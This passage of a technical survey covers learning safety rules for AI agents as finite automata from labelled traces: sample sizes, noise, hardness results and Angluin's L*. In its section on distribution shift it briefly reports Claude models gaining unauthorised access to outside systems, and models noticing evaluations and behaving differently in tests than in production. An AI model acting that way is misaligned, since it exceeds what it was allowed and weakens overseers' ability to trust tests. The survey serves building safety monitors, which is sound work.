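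There are at most nk + 1 extensions, counting the empty trace, and n access strings to compare them with. Each comparison needs at most two traces, each with at most 2n − 2 actions. The sample therefore has at most roughly 2n²k traces and fewer than about 4n³k actions in total, both polynomial in n and k. *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* (Balachander, Filiot and Gentilini, 2024) uses the same ingredients for its version of RPNI and notes that the bound on the suffixes can be linear.

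An older algorithm, which Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin described in 1973, needs a much larger sample. Parekh and Honavar explain that it requires the label of every trace up to a particular length. With 30 actions, there are 810,000 traces of length four alone.

A polynomial bound can still be large. For a rule with 20 states and 30 actions, the bound is about 24,000 traces, which is a lot for a person to label. Real samples can be much smaller than the bound, as the experiments in the next part show.

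RPNI's running time is also manageable, at most cubic in the total length of the traces according to Giantamidis and Tripakis. Finding the smallest DFA that fits an arbitrary sample is NP-hard, but RPNI does not solve that problem. It is guaranteed to find the smallest DFA for the true rule only when the sample is characteristic.

### When every step has a label

When a reviewer can mark the exact step at which a run went wrong, the natural model is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine that produces an output in every state it enters. A DFA is a Moore machine with two possible outputs, accept and reject. A trace for a Moore machine records the output at the start and after each action, so a trace of m actions gives m + 1 labels.

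Giantamidis and Tripakis adapt characteristic samples to this setting. The conditions are similar, but a trace now counts as part of the sample if it is the beginning of a longer trace in it. For the read, send and clear rule, the step-by-step labels of r r s show that r and r r are permitted and that the violation comes at the third step, so the teacher no longer has to list r r separately.

Their procedure gives seven traces for this rule: s s, c s, r c s, r r s, r s c, r s r and r s s. The last three are needed to determine what happens after a violation. If the learner is set up in advance to treat violations as permanent, the single trace r s can replace those three.

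Giantamidis and Tripakis tested three algorithms on random machines with 25 inputs and 25 outputs. For each machine they generated a characteristic sample, trained the algorithms on it and tested the learned machines on traces twice as long as the longest training trace. The simplest algorithm only builds the prefix tree and adds loops where edges are missing. The second writes each output as a string of bits, runs RPNI separately for every bit and combines the results. The third, MooreMI, merges states for all the bits at once and keeps a merge only if it is consistent with the sample for every bit.

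| | 50 states | 150 states |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of training traces | 1,305 | 4,540 |
| Average length of a training trace | 3.5 | 4 |
| Traces fully correct, prefix tree with loops | 0% | 0% |
| Traces fully correct, RPNI for each bit | 0% | no result within 60 seconds |
| Traces fully correct, MooreMI | 100% | 100% |
| Average time, MooreMI | 0.35 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

MooreMI's perfect score was expected because Giantamidis and Tripakis prove that it always recovers the machine from a characteristic sample. These machines have 1,250 and 3,750 transitions, so the teacher needed only slightly more than one short trace per transition. Safety rules may need more traces per transition, because states that give one of 25 outputs are much easier to tell apart than states that only accept or reject.

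The second algorithm's failure shows that a sample sufficient for one learner may not be sufficient for another. The algorithm learns a separate automaton for each output bit and then combines them. A suffix that separates two states may do so in only one bit, so the sample may lack the evidence required to learn the others. When the target machines had 50 states, the combined automata had 8,925 on average. EDSM, the relative of RPNI that appeared in the comparison on agent logs, has no guarantee of identification in the limit, according to Giantamidis and Tripakis.

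### Limits of the guarantee

RPNI has no way to check whether its sample is characteristic. Suppose r instead toggles access to the secret, so that a second r in a row closes it again, and sending is forbidden only while access is open. The faulty automaton learned from the sample without r r s, with both states accepting, is exactly right for this system. The permitted traces s s, c s, r r, r c s and r, together with the forbidden trace r s, are a characteristic sample for the toggle rule. These six traces are also correctly labelled under the read, send and clear rule, but the automaton learned from them then allows a leak. RPNI runs identically in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing what a second read does.

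The guarantee also assumes that every label is correct. If a reviewer mistakenly marks r r s as permitted, RPNI makes the bad merge and returns an automaton that fits the sample. Further correct labels don't necessarily reveal the mistake. Suppose another reviewer correctly marks c r r s as forbidden. Under the true rule, both traces should have the same label, but RPNI can satisfy the two conflicting labels by not merging c into ε. The automaton then wrongly treats the start of a run and the moment after a clear as different states.

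If the true rule isn't regular, like the rule that compares the number of reads with the number of clears, RPNI still returns a DFA for every sample, but each DFA is wrong about some trace. If the alphabet is too coarse, two runs with different labels may become the same trace, and then no rule fits the sample.

To find the access strings and distinguishing suffixes, the teacher needs a complete automaton for the rule, and a teacher who has one could hand it over directly. A reviewer who can only recognise bad runs does not have these strings and suffixes to work from. The most useful violations are also odd ones, such as reading twice and then sending, which few people would think to write down and which may never appear in a log.

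## How many randomly drawn traces are enough

Most logs contain whatever mix of runs users and agents produce, not examples chosen to teach the rule, and reviewers label a random selection. A learner can't count on recovering the exact rule from such a sample. But if a small automaton can check the rule, a manageable number of labelled traces is enough to learn an approximation that is rarely wrong on future runs from the same source.

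### The PAC guarantee

Suppose an unknown probability distribution D generates traces independently, and every trace in the sample has its correct label. The error of a learned rule is the probability that it mislabels a new trace from D. A learner PAC-learns a class H of rules if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number m such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner produces a rule with error at most ε from m traces. The same m must work for every distribution and every true rule in H. The definition allows failure with probability up to δ because a random sample is occasionally very unrepresentative.

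For a finite class, a short argument gives m:

1. A rule with error above ε labels one random trace correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It labels all m traces correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|·e^(−εm).
3. This is no greater than δ when

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

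With that many traces, every rule in H that agrees with all their labels probably has a small error, so any learner that outputs such a rule will work. A characteristic sample, by contrast, works only for one particular learner.

The bound doesn't rule out all the dangerous rival specifications from earlier sections. If very few runs are longer than k actions, then Pₖ, which enforces nothing after the first k actions, rarely misclassifies a run, so it is a good answer by the PAC standard.

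### Counting automata

A DFA with n states and k actions needs a next state for each of its kn combinations of state and action, and each state either accepts or rejects. There are therefore at most n^(kn) · 2ⁿ such automata. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives:

| States | Actions | ln\|H\| | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12 | about 1,500 |
| 20 | 30 | 1,811 | about 181,000 |
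| 50 | 20 | 3,947 | about 395,000 |

The first row covers the read, send and clear rule. If the learner also knows that the target is a safety property, only 730 of the 157,464 tables remain candidates, and about 960 traces are enough. Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million adds only about 1,100 traces to any row. Greater accuracy requires many more, because dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of traces by ten.

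Counting tables might seem wasteful, since many of them describe the same rule. A finer measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of traces that the class can label in every possible way. For example, one-state automata permit everything or forbid everything, so they can give a single trace either label but can't give two traces different labels. Their VC dimension is 1. For n-state DFAs with k ≥ 2 actions, Kontorovich (2009), in *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable*, gives the VC dimension as

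(k − 1 + o(1)) · n log₂ n,

where the o(1) term vanishes as n grows. With 50 states and 20 actions this is roughly 5,400, while log₂|H| is about 5,700, so the simple count loses very little. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) lists the best possible sample size for a class of VC dimension d as a constant times (1/ε)(d + log(1/δ)). No cleverer algorithm can do much better on every distribution, so a substantially smaller sample requires a stronger assumption about the rule or the runs.

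The class of all regular languages has infinite VC dimension, because every labelling of a finite set of traces matches some DFA. So no single m works for the whole class. But a learner doesn't need to know the number of states in advance, and *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) proves a bound for when the number is unknown. A simple version divides δ among the possible sizes, giving automata with n states a share of δ/(n(n + 1)), and these shares add up to δ. For 50 states, this adds about 800 traces to the 395,000.

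The guarantee then depends on the size of the automaton that the learner returns. If the automaton only memorises the sample as a prefix tree, it may have nearly as many states as the log has actions, and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

For regular rules, finding a small automaton that fits the traces may be harder than labelling enough of them. Labelling 395,000 runs at a minute each would take one person over three years of full-time work, which is a lot but feasible for a large developer. Finding the automaton can be computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

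### When violations are rare

A learner can meet the PAC standard and still miss every violation. If one run in 10,000 breaks the rule, the specification "everything is permitted" has an error of 0.0001, a hundredth of the tolerance ε = 0.01. A random sample of 1,500 runs has about an 86% chance of containing no violations, in which case this specification fits the whole sample.

A more useful target is the share of violations that the learned rule permits. Call the tolerated share α. A rule that permits more than this share fits M randomly drawn violations with probability below e^(−αM), so the earlier argument gives

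M ≥ (1/α)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For three states and three actions, the learner needs to see about 150 violations to miss at most a tenth of all violations, and about 1,500 to miss at most a hundredth. If one run in 10,000 is a violation, that means collecting about 1.5 million runs for the first target and 15 million for the second. For 50 states and 20 actions, even the one-tenth target takes about 395 million runs.

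Serious incidents can be much rarer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a closer review found four incidents among them. Even among the flagged transcripts, that is one in 2.3 million, so 150 incidents would take about 345 million transcripts of the same kind. All four also came from tests built by a single partner, in which a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet, so a learner would get less from them than from four unrelated violations.

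If reviewers write down the violations themselves instead, α measures only how many of those get past the rule, and an agent may find others.

### Learners that never permit a violation

Another way to handle rare violations is to use a learner with one-sided error, which PAC-learns the class and never returns a rule that permits a forbidden trace. Natarajan introduced this model in 1987. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) restates his theorem that such a learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and is "minimally consistent". A class is minimally consistent if, for every sample of labelled traces, one of the rules consistent with the sample permits only traces that all the others also permit.

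The learner considers every rule in the class that permits all the permitted traces in the log, and permits a trace only if all of those rules permit it. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, call the set of traces permitted this way the closure of the sample. The true rule is one of the rules considered, so the closure can't include anything the true rule forbids, even if the learner has seen no violations.

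This works well for classes that are closed under intersection, where combining the prohibitions of two rules always gives another rule in the class. The pair rules that a log of permitted runs can settle are one example, but they forget a read as soon as the agent waits. A class with a better memory consists of constraints of the form

"no x after y unless z has come since",

where x, y and z can be any actions and a rule is any set of such constraints. The read, send and clear rule is the single constraint with x = s, y = r and z = c. The learner starts with all possible constraints and deletes each one that a permitted run breaks. No permitted run breaks a constraint of the true rule, so r w w w s stays forbidden however often the log shows harmless waiting.

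With 20 actions, there are 8,000 constraints and at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ rules. About 555,000 random permitted runs are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that the learner blocks at most 1% of new permitted runs. The learner permits no violations, however few runs it has seen. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that, despite this caution, the closure method needs at most a constant factor more data than the best possible learner for any class closed under intersection.

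As with pair rules, the guarantee fails if the true rule is outside the class. Suppose sending (s) is dangerous only after the agent has read both of two particular files (r₁ and r₂). The runs r₁ s, r₂ s and r₁ r₂ are all permitted, and together they make the learner delete every constraint that could block the dangerous run r₁ r₂ s.

Switching to a class that covers more rules brings back the data problem and makes it much worse. For any trace u, there is a rule that forbids only u and its continuations. A DFA can check this rule with only two more states than u has actions. If no permitted run in the log begins with u, the rule fits the log, so a learner that must never permit a violation has to block u.

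With ten states, u can be eight actions long, and 20 possible actions give 25.6 billion traces of that length. Suppose the true rule permits everything and runs are equally likely to start with any of these traces. After a million runs, a learner with one-sided error would still block more than 99.99% of new runs. An ordinary PAC learner needs only about 47,000 traces for the same class with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With no limit on the number of states, the learner with one-sided error can permit only the permitted runs it has already seen and their prefixes.

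The relevant measure is the size of the largest set of traces such that, for each trace, some rule in the class forbids it and permits the others. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) calls this the 1-centred star number and credits the concept to Hanneke. For the ten-state automata, it is at least 25.6 billion.

Natarajan also conjectured that his condition would apply when a learner sees only permitted runs, may occasionally permit a forbidden one, and must return a rule from the class. Ben-David and colleagues disproved this. Suppose every rule in the class approves exactly one outside address from an infinite list, and the log contains no outside messages. The learner must approve some address, so it can't be certain to avoid a violation. But if it picks at random from 1,000 candidates, the chance that it approves any particular forbidden address is at most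 1/1,000. A safety monitor usually doesn't need to use a rule from the class, and approving no outside address is safer.

### When runs in use differ from the log

All of these sample sizes are calculated for future runs that come from the same distribution as the log. If no run is more than c times as common in use as it was in the log, an error of ε can grow to at most cε. If some runs in use could never have appeared in the log, there is no such limit. Enforcing the rule can itself change the distribution, because an agent that can't send directly after reading may try other sequences.

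Logs from safety tests are especially doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in production. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A log of test runs may therefore contain too many violations or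 too few, and they may be of the wrong kinds.

One partial remedy is to make the test runs resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that uses real conversations with a recently deployed model, stripped of identifying details, to simulate the deployment of its successor. This should reduce the mismatch, though users may ask the new model for things they didn't ask of the old one.

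### When some labels are wrong

The PAC bound also assumes correct labels, but reviewers make mistakes. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied the case where each label is wrong at random with the same probability η < 1/2. The true rule may then disagree with some labels, so the learner instead chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest.

This works because random mistakes rarely favour the same wrong rule often enough. A wrong rule can match as many labels as the true one only if at least half the labels are wrong on the traces where the two rules differ. For a rule with error above ε, a standard estimate puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−εm(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))). Adding up over all rules, as before, gives

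m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

For the three-state example with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the cost of noise is:

| Wrong labels | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| none | about 1,500 |
| 5% | about 2,650 |
| 20% | about 7,500 |
| 40% | about 74,000 |

If the noise rate η is 1/2 − Δ, the number of traces needed grows roughly as 1/Δ² when Δ is small. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends this to infinite classes with VC dimension d, where about d/(εΔ²) traces are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate in advance, since Angluin and Laird show how to estimate it from the data if it is below one half.

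A moderate rate of random labelling mistakes is therefore tolerable when ε = 0.01 is good enough. The same rate does much more damage when violations are rare. If one run in 10,000 is a violation and 5% of labels are wrong, only about one in 530 of the runs marked forbidden really is forbidden. One-sided learning is even more sensitive to wrong labels. If a reviewer marks r s as permitted just once, the learner with the 8,000 constraints deletes the one that matters. It could wait to delete a constraint until many runs marked permitted break it, but then it could no longer guarantee that it never permits a violation.

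Noise also makes the computation harder. Many noise-tolerant algorithms use only averages over the sample, such as the share of permitted runs that contain a read. Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues explain in *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) why this approach fails for DFAs in general. For runs of N actions, where each action is one of two kinds, a DFA with 2N + 1 states can check whether one kind occurs an even number of times at certain positions. When all runs are equally likely, averages reveal almost nothing about which positions the DFA checks.

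More data doesn't correct mistakes that reviewers make consistently. Suppose they notice a send directly after a read but overlook one that comes after some waiting. Their labels then fit the rule "never s directly after r" perfectly, so as traces are added, the learner becomes more likely to return a rule that permits r w s.

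## Why computing the rule can be infeasible

A learner may have all the labelled traces it needs and still be unable to work out the rule in a reasonable time. With 50 states and 20 actions, there are around 10¹⁷¹⁴ ways to fill in the automaton's table, far too many to try one by one until one fits the labels. Faster methods exist, but there is strong evidence that no method is fast in every case, whatever kind of program the learner returns.

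### Finding the smallest automaton

Gold and Angluin showed in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA consistent with a sample is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no such algorithm exists.

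*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) describes a short proof by Zhang that can be extended to safety properties with a small change. Suppose an agent can open files and send to outside addresses. Reviewers have permitted every trace that consists only of opening a single file. They have also found that some pairs of files conflict, meaning that there is some address to which the agent may send after opening one of the two files but not after opening the other.

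An automaton that fits these labels must be in different states after the two files of a conflicting pair, because the same send is permitted in one case and forbidden in the other. Files that don't conflict can lead to the same state. Finding the fewest states is therefore the same as finding the fewest colours for the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If the network needs K colours, the smallest consistent DFA has K + 1 states, including "violated". Deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-hard, so with enough different actions, it is hard to decide whether even four states are enough.

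In this sample every prefix of every trace has a label, so marking each step of a run doesn't remove the difficulty.

Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that finding even a fairly small consistent automaton is hard. If the smallest consistent DFA has m states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding one with at most mᶜ states, for any constant c, unless P = NP. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014) strengthened this result in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*. They showed that, for samples totalling n bits and any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish samples that some DFA with n^ε states fits from samples for which every consistent DFA has at least n^(1−ε) states. For a sample of a million bits and ε = 1/6, that would mean distinguishing samples that a 10-state DFA fits from samples that require at least 100,000 states. A prefix tree that memorises the sample needs only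 about n states, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an automaton much smaller than that.

Chalermsook and colleagues conclude from this that no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn DFAs if it has to return a DFA, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

Dumitru and colleagues show that finding the smallest DFA stays NP-hard even when the sample is one long run over two actions, labelled at every step. They join the test traces into one string and put a long block of one repeated action before each test. Any sufficiently small automaton must reach the same state at the end of every block, so the blocks work as resets. It is still an open question whether an efficient algorithm could come close to the smallest DFA in this case. The labels in that run switch back and forth between permitted and forbidden, which can't happen under a safety property.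 The file example has no such switches, but it needs many separate runs.

### Why RPNI is fast anyway

RPNI is fast because it never reconsiders a merge it has kept. Unless the sample is characteristic, a merge can fit the labels but later lead to more states than necessary. Suppose there are four files, and file 1 conflicts with file 3, file 3 with file 4, and file 4 with file 2. RPNI takes the files in order and merges each one into the first existing state that the labels allow.

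| File | Conflicts with | State after opening it, RPNI | State after opening it, smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A | A |
| 2 | 4 | A | B |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | B | B |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | C | A |

With "violated", RPNI produces an automaton with four states when three are enough. This happens because it groups files 1 and 2 together, which no label rules out at that point. If the sample also includes one forbidden trace that opens file 2 and then sends to the address from the conflict between 1 and 3, RPNI keeps files 1 and 2 apart and finds the three-state automaton.

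The waste can be much larger. Suppose 200 files come in 100 pairs, and the first file of each pair conflicts with the second file of every other pair. If RPNI takes the files pair by pair, it ends with 101 states, although three are enough.

A characteristic sample contains the traces that rule out such merges, but a random log may not.

### A decryption key inside an automaton

The learner can return any program that labels new traces correctly, such as a neural network, instead of an automaton. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant (1994) proved that this freedom doesn't make the problem easy, assuming that certain encryption systems, such as RSA, are secure.

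1. The owner of the key chooses two large primes p and q and publishes N = pq and an exponent e. The owner also computes a secret exponent d, chosen so that de leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone can encrypt a number x as y = xᵉ mod N, but decrypting it as x = yᵈ mod N requires d.
2. Each trace spells out y, its repeated squares y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on (all mod N), and the numbers N and e. Two actions are enough, one for each binary digit. The trace is permitted if x is odd and forbidden if x is even.
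3. An attacker who knows only N and e can make any number of correctly labelled traces by choosing x first and then encrypting it.
4. The attacker trains the learner on these traces and then applies the learned program to a trace made from an intercepted y. The program predicts whether the unknown x is odd.
5. Earlier work by Alexi and colleagues shows that predicting this slightly better than chance is enough to recover the whole of x. An efficient learner would therefore break RSA.

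The argument applies to DFAs because a fairly small DFA can compute the label if it has d built in. For example, if p = 3, q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, then N = 33, and x = 5 becomes y = 26. Squaring 26 repeatedly mod 33 gives 16 and 25. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, multiplying 26, 16 and 25 mod 33 gives back 5. The trace already contains the squares, so only the multiplication is left, which a polynomial-size Boolean formula can do.

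Pitt and Warmuth showed how to turn a formula into an automaton. The trace repeats its contents many times, and the automaton reads one digit in each copy. The value of that digit determines which digit it reads in the next copy. The automaton's state only needs to record a place in the formula and a position in the trace, so the number of states stays polynomial.

Kearns and Valiant give a similar construction based on squaring mod N. Inverting this squaring is as hard as factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. In both constructions, the labelled traces contain enough information to determine a good rule, but the learner has no fast way to find it.

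These proofs assume more than P ≠ NP. Chalermsook and colleagues cite a result showing that many standard ways of deriving such a theorem from NP-hardness would have very unlikely consequences, so the stronger assumptions may be hard to avoid.

### Uniformly random traces

The traces in the RSA argument have a very special form. In 1989, Pitt asked whether DFAs become learnable if the traces are uniformly random, meaning that every sequence of a given length is equally likely. Daniely and Vardi (2021) proved in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that DFAs are still not learnable in this case if local pseudorandom generators exist.

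Such a generator starts from a secret string of n random bits. It publishes nˢ random lists of k positions in that string, where s > 1. For each list, it applies a fixed function to the k secret bits at those positions and outputs the resulting bit. The assumption is that for every s there are a constant k and a function for which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the outputs from coin flips with an advantage above 1/3.

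Daniely and Vardi use a learner for DFAs to do that. They encode each list as part of a random-looking trace and use the corresponding output bit as its label. If the bits come from the generator, a small DFA with the secret string built in fits all the labels, so the learner can predict labels it hasn't seen. No program can predict coin flips better than chance, so testing the learner on held-out traces reveals where the bits came from. The result holds even if the learner only has to beat chance by 1/nᶜ, for any constant c, where n is now the length of the traces.

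Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions*, list the assumptions known to make DFAs hard to learn.

| No efficient algorithm can … | Hard for some sources of traces | Hard for uniformly random traces |
|---|---|---|
| break RSA, factor Blum integers or recognise squares mod N | yes | no proof listed |
| certify that typical random k-SAT formulas (large logic puzzles made of short clauses) have no solution | yes | no proof listed |
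| distinguish the output of a local pseudorandom generator from coin flips | yes | yes |
| recover a hidden parity from noisy equations with few variables each | yes | no proof listed |

The list dates from October 2025. None of its four assumptions has been proved, and a new algorithm could refute any one of them. If at least one is true, learning DFAs is hard for some sources of traces. But the hardness result for uniformly random traces depends entirely on the assumption about local generators.

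A large quantum computer could factor integers efficiently, which would break the assumptions in the first row. Hardness results can also rest on lattice problems, which cryptographers use to protect against quantum computers. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a proof that, if one such problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn intersections of halfspaces, which are rules requiring each of several weighted sums to pass a threshold. Polynomial-size Boolean formulas can express these rules, so Pitt and Warmuth's construction extends the result to DFAs.

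Writing the rule as a regular expression, the pattern notation used in text search, doesn't make it easier to learn. A short expression may need an exponentially larger DFA, and a small DFA may need an exponentially longer expression, so the hardness of learning regular expressions needs a separate proof. Attias and colleagues show that short regular expressions are hard to learn from uniformly random traces under the local generator assumption. They also show that regular expressions can remain hard to learn when the learner can choose traces and ask for their labels, although DFAs then become tractable.

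### Safety properties are no easier

Knowing that the rule is a safety property might seem to help, since every label then says something about other traces. But any rule L about traces of length n can be turned into a safety property that is just as hard to learn:

- permit every trace with fewer than n actions
- permit a longer trace, or one of exactly n actions, if and only if its first n actions form a trace in L

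This new rule is prefix-closed. Let u be a prefix of a permitted trace t. If u has fewer than n actions, the rule permits it. Otherwise, u and t have the same first n actions, so they have the same label.

The new rule and L give the same labels to traces of exactly n actions. An attacker could therefore run a learner for safety properties on the hard traces from the cryptographic arguments, with their labels unchanged, and its predictions would be just as useful. The automaton also stays small. If a DFA with m states checks L, one with at most mn + 2 states checks the new rule. The new DFA runs the original while counting to n, then moves to a state that permits everything or one that forbids everything.

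Prefix closure does not help the learner here because all the shorter traces are permitted anyway. Labels for individual steps do not help either, since the first n − 1 steps are never violations.

Reviewers could provide even more detail by marking, at every step of a permitted run, which next actions could still lead to a permitted run. If the rule only fixes certain actions at certain positions, one fully labelled trace reveals the whole rule. But Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, prove that these labels don't make DFAs learnable in general. They extend each trace by one action and change the rule so that every label except one is the same for all traces. The remaining label shows whether the original trace was permitted. They had argued in a 2023 workshop paper that such labels make learning feasible,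 and they now say that this was wrong.

### Neural networks and gradient training

The cryptographic results also apply to neural networks, because training and running a network are computations. If the assumptions behind these results hold, no polynomial-time training method can learn every small automaton from examples.

Other results, about gradient training, need no cryptographic assumption. They concern statistical-query learners, which use only averages over the sample and fail on DFAs that check a hidden parity. Giapitzakis and colleagues show that it can be hard for these learners even to track the state of a semiautomaton, which is an automaton without a fixed start state or accepting states. The learner sees a starting state and a sequence of actions and must predict the final state.

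Giapitzakis and colleagues construct N! semiautomata with N states each. In each semiautomaton, every action either swaps two states or does nothing, as decided by a coin flip. After T random actions, two of these semiautomata starting in the same random state agree on the final state with probability

1/N + error, where |error| ≤ (1 − 1/(2N))ᵀ.

Two unrelated machines would agree with probability 1/N. With ten states, the error falls below one in 3.6 million after about 295 actions. Averages over random traces therefore give almost no information about which of the N! semiautomata produced the traces. As N grows, a statistical-query learner needs either more than polynomially many averages or more than polynomial precision. The construction uses unusually many actions, on the order of N³ ln N.

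Giapitzakis and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Abbe and colleagues, who showed that stochastic gradient descent with large batches or low-precision gradients is equivalent in power to statistical queries. The bound therefore suggests that networks trained this way will struggle to learn some kinds of state tracking from final states alone. Daniely and Vardi note that the statistical-query model leaves out gradient descent that processes examples one at a time, so the bound doesn't cover that kind of training.

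### How far the worst case matters

All these theorems describe what happens as rules grow, but many useful rules are small. A computer can check all 157,464 three-state tables for the read, send and clear rule almost instantly.

The cryptographic examples are also very artificial. With primes of 1,024 bits, a common size for RSA, Kearns and Valiant's encoding takes about 4.2 million binary digits, not counting their repetitions in the trace. A real safety rule would not contain a decryption key. However, the theorems mean that no efficient learner can have a guarantee for every small automaton, so any efficient method needs an additional assumption about the rule or the traces.

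One possible assumption is that the automaton is typical, as if its table had been filled in at random. *Random DFA's Can Be Approximately Learned from Sparse Uniform Examples* (Lang, 1992) reports experiments in which such automata could be approximately learned from fairly few random traces. Kontorovich announced a proof in July 2009 but withdrew it the same month after Angluin and Reyzin found an error. (The formula for the VC dimension quoted from that paper is an older theorem and doesn't depend on the withdrawn proof.) *Learning a Random DFA from Uniform Strings and State Information* (Angluin and Chen, 2015) gives an algorithm for the easier case where the learner also sees which state each trace reaches. When *Open Problem* (Fish and Reyzin, 2017) posed the question again for ordinary labels, no known algorithm was faster than brute force.

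Cheng (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*, solved the problem for two actions and uniformly random traces. To reconstruct the hidden states, a learner would like to know how two different continuations from the same state are labelled, but each trace shows only one continuation. Cheng's algorithm gets this information from averages:

1. It picks a short history and two continuations, and finds the average label of the traces that end in the history followed by each continuation.
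2. It multiplies the two averages. The product describes two independent runs that read the same history from different, unknown states. By the end of the history, some of these pairs of runs have reached the same state and others haven't.
3. It repeats the calculation for histories that are one action longer, by which time slightly more pairs have met.
4. It takes a weighted difference of the two results. The pairs that are still apart nearly cancel out, leaving an estimate of how both continuations behave from a single state.

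The algorithm works for almost all random tables, whatever the start and accepting states, but its proven bounds are impractically large. For traces of length n, a basic version needs a first batch of about n^573,722 traces, though much of this may come from the proof rather than the algorithm itself. When Cheng tested the step that reconstructs the automaton, using exact averages instead of samples, it recovered 58 of 61 automata with up to 16 states from quite short histories.

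The outcome depends on both the automaton and the traces:

| | Worst-case traces | Uniformly random traces |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case automaton | hard (Kearns and Valiant) | hard (Daniely and Vardi) |
| Random automaton | hard for statistical-query learners, as Giapitzakis and colleagues report from earlier work | polynomial time (Cheng) |

The positive result has little relevance to safety rules, because long uniformly random traces are a poor way to learn them. Such traces usually contain a violation. Under the read, send and clear rule, only about 0.13% of uniformly random traces of 50 actions are permitted, so a learner that forbids everything is right about 99.87% of the time.

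Another possible assumption is that simple traces are common. Parekh and Honavar measure the simplicity of a trace by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that prints it. They assume that each trace has a probability of roughly 2^(−K). If a short program can describe the automaton, a short program can also generate each trace in the automaton's characteristic sample. Each of these traces is then likely enough to appear in a random log of polynomial size, so RPNI can recover the rule efficiently.

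This works only for automata with very short descriptions, whose length grows logarithmically with the number of states. To cover all DFAs, Parekh and Honavar instead favour traces that are simple for someone who already knows the rule. That is reasonable if a teacher picks the examples, but the users whose requests fill an agent's log aren't trying to illustrate its safety rule.

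## When the learner may ask for labels

Suppose a reviewer will label any trace the learner proposes. The learner can then ask about "read, read, send" without waiting for that trace to appear in a log. If somebody also tells the learner whether its finished rule is correct, it can recover any DFA exactly in polynomial time, which random labelled traces probably don't allow.

### Angluin's L*

Angluin published the standard algorithm, L*, in 1987. It uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks for the label of one trace. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete rule and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a trace that the rule labels wrongly.

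L* keeps the labels in an observation table. Each row belongs to a trace and each column to a continuation, and each entry is the label of the trace formed by appending the column's continuation to the row's trace. If two rows differ, their traces must lead to different states of the true automaton. *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) describes the following version.

1. The learner starts with the empty trace ε as its only state and only column, and adds a row for each one-action extension of a state.
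2. The table is closed if every extension has the same entries as some state. If an extension matches none, it becomes a new state and the learner adds its extensions too.
3. From a closed table, the learner builds an automaton, called the conjecture, and asks an equivalence query about it.
4. If a counterexample comes back, the learner replaces longer and longer beginnings of it with the trace of the state that the conjecture reaches there, asking for a label each time. The first label is the true one and the last is the conjecture's wrong one, so the label changes somewhere along the way. What remains of the counterexample after that point becomes a new column, and the learner returns to step 2.

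Angluin's original version adds the counterexample and all its prefixes as rows, so two state rows can have identical entries. The table must then also be consistent, which the lecture notes *CS 4510* define to mean that equal state rows stay equal after any further action.

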